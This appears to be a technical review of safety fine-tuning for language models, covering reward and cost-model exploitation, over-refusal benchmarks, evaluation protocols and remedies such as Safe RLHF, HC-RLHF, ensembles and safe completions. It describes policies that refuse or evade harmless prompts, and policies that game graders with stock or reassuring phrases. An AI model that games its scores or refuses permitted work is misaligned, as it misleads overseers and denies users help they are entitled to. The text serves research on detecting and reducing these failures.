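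Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 publications on reducing bias in preference learning. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, though the evidence for two of these came from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve found that the policy's answers improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 reported enough to certify a successful repair, and none measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that shifted in the length-penalty experiment. This doesn't mean that the methods fail. One of the five with a recorded failure still improved quality with four of the five reward models tested.

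### Independent measures and their blind spots

A held-out gold scorer is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the reward and cost models used in training. A larger network trained on the same comparisons avoids some of the errors that come from the network but keeps those that come from the labels. Labels from new annotators with different instructions would help more. The scorer also needs testing on answers from late in training, which may be as unlike its own training data as they are unlike the reward model's.

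Human ratings avoid relying on another learned score, but raters are expensive, disagree with each other, and may be unable to tell whether, for example, a drug dose is right. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 4 to 2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 1,100 rated answers from each policy.

Model judges are cheaper than human ones, but they can favour length and vagueness. A bias that affects two versions of a policy equally largely cancels out when they are compared, but these biases favour the later version if training makes answers longer or vaguer. Dai and colleagues describe GPT-4 and human judgements of their policies as almost consistent, but the helpfulness ratings imply that the final policy would beat Alpaca-7B 89 percent of the time according to people and 80 percent according to GPT-4. Researchers should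 therefore check a model judge against people at several points in training.

Length-controlled comparisons are meant to remove one of these biases. AlpacaEval, a widely used test with a model judge, fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This is a good check on padding, but it can penalize refusals too little. If a policy's answers are short because it refuses, the adjustment may attribute some of its losses to length instead of to the refusals.

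Length is also connected to other features, such as whether an answer takes the user's side. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people describing personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. An adjustment that raises the scores of short answers could therefore also favour flattery.

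To detect over-refusal, researchers need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 such prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. One of the harmless prompts asks how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench, from 2024, has roughly 80,000 prompts, which a language model wrote by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still look alarming. Automatic rewriting makes it easy to add new prompts, but some of them may not be clearly harmless.

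Both sets are public, so their prompts may end up in training data. Counting refusals misses vague answers, and a program that looks for stock phrases can miss refusals in unusual wording. Other companies' models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a particular constraint, so the fine-tuned model should be compared with the reference model on the same prompts. With independent samples, detecting a rise in refusals from 10 to 15 percent takes about 700 answers per policy.

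### A protocol for a run with two scores

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model by optimizing against it from at least two different reference models. They advise measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user, using a judge that doesn't share the reward's specification. Applying this advice to a constrained run requires additional measurements.

Researchers should save the policy at fixed KL distances from the reference model, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. They should also train a policy with a fixed weight on the cost, perhaps set to the average multiplier from the constrained run, and save it at the same distances, since the two runs can drift at different speeds. Each saved policy should then answer the same held-out prompts several times, with the sampling settings used in training. The prompts should include ordinary questions, harmful requests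 and harmless prompts that resemble them.

For each saved policy, the researchers would record:

- the average reward and cost scores, and the current multiplier;
- independent ratings of helpfulness and harm, from raters who don't know which policy wrote the answer;
- answer length, separately for refusals and other answers;
- the shares of refusals and vague answers on harmless prompts, with specific reference answers to help raters spot vagueness;
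- the share of answers with a cost above zero, and the spread of cost scores.

The spread has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(c \mid x)\big]$$

The first term measures differences between prompts. If it is large, the policy may be meeting the limit through safety compensation, with very low cost scores on easy prompts offsetting harmful answers to others. The second measures differences between answers to the same prompt. If it shrinks toward zero, the policy may be collapsing onto a template.

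These are the patterns to look for as the KL distance grows:

| | Training scores | Independent ratings | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost exploitation | Cost falls | Harm falls much less than the cost score suggests, or not at all | More refusals, vague answers or stock phrases on harmless prompts |
| Reward exploitation | Reward rises | Helpfulness stalls or falls | Longer answers, and little or no gain at equal length |
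| Leakage | Average cost stays at its limit while reward rises | Harm rises | More harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe |

A real run could show several of these at once. Cost exploitation is especially easy to miss when the constraint is active, because the multiplier keeps the average cost near its limit. The cost of harmless answers may then fall while the cost of harmful ones rises. Researchers should look at each group of prompts separately.

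Leakage and cost exploitation can also look alike, since in both cases the cost model gives low scores to harmful answers. Editing the answers can help distinguish them. For example, if the policy has started adding a reassuring sentence, researchers can delete it and score the answer again. If the cost score rises but human raters see no difference in harm, the sentence was lowering the score without making the answer safer, which is cost exploitation. If neither changes, the harm probably comes from something the cost model doesn't measure, which suggests leakage.

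### What the constrained-training papers measured

The main texts of the three papers discussed above cover only part of this list:

| | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost scores | After each round, from the unified models | For the final policies, from the training models | At several multipliers, including from the unified models |
| Independent ratings | People and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
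| Spread of cost | Scatter plots | Scatter plots | Averages only |
| Answer length | No | No | No |
| KL distance | No | No | No |
| Refusals and vague answers on harmless prompts | No | No | No |

Safe RLHF has the strongest independent evidence because people judged its policies for both helpfulness and harm. It also plots the multiplier and the average cost during the first round, but it has human ratings only for finished policies, so we can't tell whether quality peaked earlier in a round. In later tests, Peng and colleagues also measured the share of answers with a cost above zero, but not over-refusal. Moskovitz and colleagues tracked an independent quality measure throughout training, but they had no harm score.

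Some of these gaps could be filled without new training. The Peking group released its first-round policy, whose average cost in later tests was about −12. Comparing its answers with Alpaca-7B's on several hundred harmless prompts would show how much of that low score came from refusing or avoiding questions it could have answered.

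## Which changes to the scores or the constraint reduce exploitation?

Exploitation depends on an error in a score, so the most direct remedy is to correct the error. Developers can also keep the scores and change how training uses them, by discounting scores that look unreliable, tightening the limit on average cost, or combining the two scores with a different formula. Researchers have tried all of these, but few experiments used both a reward model and a cost model, and even fewer measured evasion.

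### New labels in every round

As training changes the policy, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. Developers can pause, have annotators compare the policy's latest answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. New labels can correct any mistake annotators notice, whereas ODIN corrects only for length. Dai and colleagues collected new labels between rounds of Safe RLHF, but they changed too much else at the same time to show what the labels contributed.

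*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF by itself. The experiment ran for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the preference labels in place of human annotators, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had a positive gold score at that distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

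The best results came from training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds, rather than on only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round also helped. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimized early and later rounds didn't correct it. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Safe RLHF also continued from the previous policy, but with a much stronger KL penalty, so less overoptimization probably carried over between rounds.

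The gold model both labelled the answers and graded the results, so the labels contained no mistakes by the experiment's own standard. Human annotators who favour long answers in the first round will probably still favour them in the fourth. Wolf and colleagues trained no cost model, but the same problem should arise with one. If annotators mark every empty answer as safe, collecting more refusals will only strengthen the cost model's bias towards them.

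### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, trains the cost model on different labels. It makes two charges against the cost model in Safe RLHF.

First, the old cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says that nobody can without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The old cost model flagged this response as unsafe with a score of 0.80, while the new one gave it 0.05. By the old cost model's scores, the Safe RLHF policy handled only 32 of XSTest's 450 prompts correctly, while human reviewers put the number at 400.

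That gap is hard to reconcile with the tests by Peng and colleagues, in which the Peking group's released cost model rated 90.6 percent of the Safe RLHF policy's answers as safe. The prompts were different, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But on XSTest the old cost model also flagged most of the policy's correct refusals of harmful requests, so a difference in scale or threshold may have contributed, along with any sensitivity to keywords.

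The second criticism is that ranking can push a safe answer's cost above zero. Suppose annotators label two answers safe but always rank the first as more harmful, and the second answer's cost is fixed at −0.9. The comparisons push the first answer's cost $C$ up, and its "safe" label pushes it down. Under the paper's assumption, $K$ answers produce $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. With five answers, the comparisons therefore count twice as much as the label, and the best-fitting cost is about +0.1, which wrongly classifies the first answer as unsafe.

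However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes a label term for both answers in every comparison, so the labels grow as fast as the comparisons. With equal weights, the best-fitting cost satisfies

$$\sigma(C) = \sigma(-0.9 - C)$$

which gives $C = -0.45$, and the answer stays on the safe side. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the later Safe RLHF cost models put some test answers on the wrong side of zero.

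The new cost model is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Its score is the probability that an answer is unsafe. This limits one kind of exploitation, because once an answer scores 0.05, sounding safer can lower its score by at most another 0.05. The model's safe ratings were also fairly accurate. Experts agreed with 842 of the 898 it gave to answers from the new policy.

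The method also replaces the adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ on any excess over the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\; 0\big)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\epsilon$ of the limit, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the penalty has to be twice as large.) With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.05, the penalty would be 200. The researchers used smaller values in practice. At 30, all the answers scored as safe, but many had low rewards. When the penalty varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, still scored as unsafe.

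The new cost model scored 106 of the new policy's answers to 120 jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but only the new policy had trained against that cost model. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On 1,172 prompts, the new policy won 59 percent of comparisons for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness, counting ties as half.

Human reviewers counted 225 correct non-refusals for the new policy and 221 for Safe RLHF on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so the new policy doesn't seem to refuse more often. The Safe RLHF policy also seems to have refused at most about one in eight of these prompts, fewer than its very low average cost might suggest. Some of the answers counted as non-refusals may still be vague.

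The new labels, like those in Safe RLHF, don't discourage evasion, because they mark an answer as unsafe only if it could help a wrongdoer, whatever the user's intent. When asked how to launder money through a business, the new policy replied that this is impossible because it is illegal, a false answer that the paper presents as safe. The lock-picking answer also counts as safe, though it is useless to the novelist. The researchers changed the cost model and the penalty together and left separate tests for future work, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

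### Caution about uncertain scores

Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score less when the models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main tests had 44 million each, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

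With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

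Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here the average is over the reward models' scores for one answer, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The result approaches the average score as $\beta$ grows and the minimum score as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with a weight of $1/(2\beta)$.

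The variance rule can penalize an answer far too much when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives −1.8, but the variance rule gives −11.6, far below the lowest score.

All these rules depend on the reward models making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors.

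*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss in gold reward from training on the average of $n$ unbiased reward models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the models share a bias, that bias limits how much the ensemble can recover. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between judges gives no information about an error they all share. For example, suppose each reward model has a shared error with a variance of 0.5 and an error of its own with the same variance. Averaging five models lowers the total variance from 1.0 to 0.6, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. Preferences for length and vagueness are probably mostly shared errors, since they appear in many reward models and can come from the labels.

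A cautious method for constrained fine-tuning would use a low estimate of reward and a high estimate of cost. A limited search found no language-model experiment that does both. In other areas of reinforcement learning, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds that underestimating future costs is a key reason for constraint violations, and reduces them by adding cost near states previously found to be unsafe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses an upper bound on cost to guarantee safety throughout training. The guarantee holds only if the true system is in a set of plausible models, which is hard to ensure for human judgements of harm.

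For language models, a high estimate of cost could make evasion worse. If we apply the formula from Hahami and colleagues to $r - \lambda c$, and the errors in the two scores are independent and follow bell curves, each answer's combined score falls by

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2 \sigma_c^2}{2\beta}$$

Cost models will tend to give different scores to an answer that mentions drug doses and similar scores to a refusal. In the invented ibuprofen example, suppose that the standard deviation of the cost is 1 for the full answer, 0.5 for the vague one and 0 for the refusal. With $\beta = 1$ and no uncertainty about reward, the refusal scores highest once the multiplier exceeds about 2.2, instead of 2.7. The higher cost estimates would also raise the average cost and therefore the multiplier.

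### A safety margin on the average cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, from June 2025, changes the constraint. During training, HC-RLHF requires the average cost $\bar c$ to stay below the limit by a margin that depends on the standard deviation $s$ of the cost scores:

$$\bar c + K s \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

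$B$ is the number of samples in a training batch, $m$ is the number of prompts held back for the final test, and the $t$ values come from Student's t distribution at the chosen confidence level. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. At 90 percent confidence, with 64 samples in a batch, 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the average cost has to be about 3.4 points below the limit. This margin makes the trained policy more likely to pass the final safety test.

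HC-RLHF makes a mistake only when it returns a policy whose long-run average cost score is over the limit. This can happen only if the upper bound calculated in the test is lower than that average, and the t distribution limits the chance of this to a chosen $\delta$. This proof assumes that sample averages are normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\delta = 0.1$. Every policy passed, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes out of 30 would happen about 4 percent of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. In single runs with stricter limits of −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met the limit and Safe RLHF didn't.

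But, as noted earlier, the test can't certify that a policy is harmless when the cost model is wrong. With $h$ for true harm on the same scale as the cost score,

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}[c] + \mathbb{E}[h - c]$$

The test accounts for sampling error in the first term. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, its margin for that error is about 0.1 points. The test doesn't measure the second term, which is the cost model's average error on this policy's answers. If the policy has learned a phrase that lowers the cost score by 2 points without making answers safer, the error is 20 times the margin, and adding more prompts won't reveal it. The larger margin during training may increase exploitation, since the policy has to lower its cost score further. The same test would provide evidence about true harm if careful human judges scored the held-out answers.

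Another stricter constraint prevents safety compensation, in which very safe answers offset harmful ones. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues proposed requiring that the policy exceed any given cost no more often than the reference model does. This still allows frequent harmful answers if the reference model often gives them. It also relies on the cost model, as does Rectified Policy Optimization, which penalizes only answers with a cost above zero.

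### Switching between scores or multiplying them

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score for prompts tagged as safety-related and for any answer with a low safety score, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Being helpful therefore couldn't offset a low safety score. But on tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't raise the reward, so a harmless but evasive answer could score as well as a harmless and helpful one.

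As Meta added more safety data, the model became safer on harmful prompts but also more cautious about harmless ones with sensitive words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Meta varied the data in this comparison, not the switching rule, so the result doesn't show that the rule caused the caution.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the approach that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Its reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1:

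$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that clearly breaks the safety policy gets $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets $s = 1$ but a low helpfulness score, so its reward is also low. An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Like the gated reward in the maths experiments, the product of the two scores gives little reward for an easy score alone.

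Suppose a full answer to the ibuprofen question has a helpfulness score of 0.9, a refusal with useful advice 0.5 and a bare refusal 0.1. If the safety grader correctly gives all three a 1, the full answer has the highest product. If it wrongly gives the full answer 0.5, that answer's product falls to 0.45 and the refusal with advice scores highest. The policy then becomes too cautious, but training still doesn't favor the bare refusal, whose product is only 0.1.

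OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned safe completion. Both answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A model judge rated the safe-completion model safer on prompts that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, though the researchers think those failures were mostly less severe.

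Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point out of four on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and general safety advice 2. The gain on harmless prompts is better evidence about over-refusal, because the judge scored only safe answers and gave needless refusals the lowest mark.

People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87 percent of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time, and the other model's 30 percent of the time. This is the best evidence so far that a remedy can reduce evasion without making answers less safe. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from multiplying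 the scores, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers.

The remaining weakness is the helpfulness score, because a policy could pad its refusals with alternatives that nobody wants. Yuan and colleagues don't report answer lengths. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler scheme that may be easier to exploit. To encourage refusals that offer alternatives, it gives an unsafe answer −1, a safe one 1.25 and a "safe and friendly" one 2.5. In 2022, Anthropic's models added assurances that users were valued and cared for, and a policy might earn the 2.5 in the same way.

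### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (June 2026) train a reasoning model directly against over-refusal. They argue that such models often settle on a refusal early, so their reasoning does little to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their method rewards the model for exploring in its reasoning how to carry out a harmful request, and separately for giving a safe answer.

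On harmful prompts, with $M$ for the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives to a piece of text, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M,\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M$$

The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive to make reasoning increasingly harmful. On ordinary prompts, the model receives a helpfulness score, the average of ratings from a reward model and an AI judge.

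Adding the two rewards together and applying the sum to the whole response soon made the answers safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on ordinary prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. When training used only responses whose answers could still become safer, the reasoning became less harmful instead. Applying each reward only to the part of the response it scored worked best.

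The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on the combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts that sound alarming. The same starting model scored 0.892 when trained only on the safety of its answers and 0.910 when trained with the summed reward. The researchers averaged the weights of four training runs for each method, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much single runs vary.

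Another test replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text and measured the safety of the final answer. On one set of prompts, SEAR scored 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety. The moderation classifier used in training also scored these answers, so exploitation of that classifier could inflate both results.

SEAR's reward on harmful prompts doesn't include helpfulness, so a curt refusal gets the same reward as an informative one. The compliance measure also counts a vague answer as a success. The experiment had no cost constraint, and nobody has tested whether the method works on larger models or alongside an adjusting multiplier.

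### Errors addressed and errors left

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New labels each round | Poor scores for new kinds of answers | Biases that annotators repeat |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Keyword sensitivity; credit for sounding ever safer | Evasive answers labelled safe |
| Ensembles of reward models | Mistakes specific to one network | Mistakes that the networks share |
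| High cost and low reward estimates | Underestimated harm, overestimated helpfulness | Shared mistakes; more pressure to refuse |
| HC-RLHF | Sampling error in the average cost | Errors in the cost model |
| Limits at every level of cost | Safe answers offsetting harmful ones | Errors in the cost model |
| Llama 2's switch | Helpfulness outweighing danger | No credit for helpfulness on tagged prompts |
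| Safe completion | Bare refusals that score well | Padded refusals; harmless answers graded unsafe |
| Competing rewards | Refusal of harmless but alarming requests | Vague answers and curt refusals |
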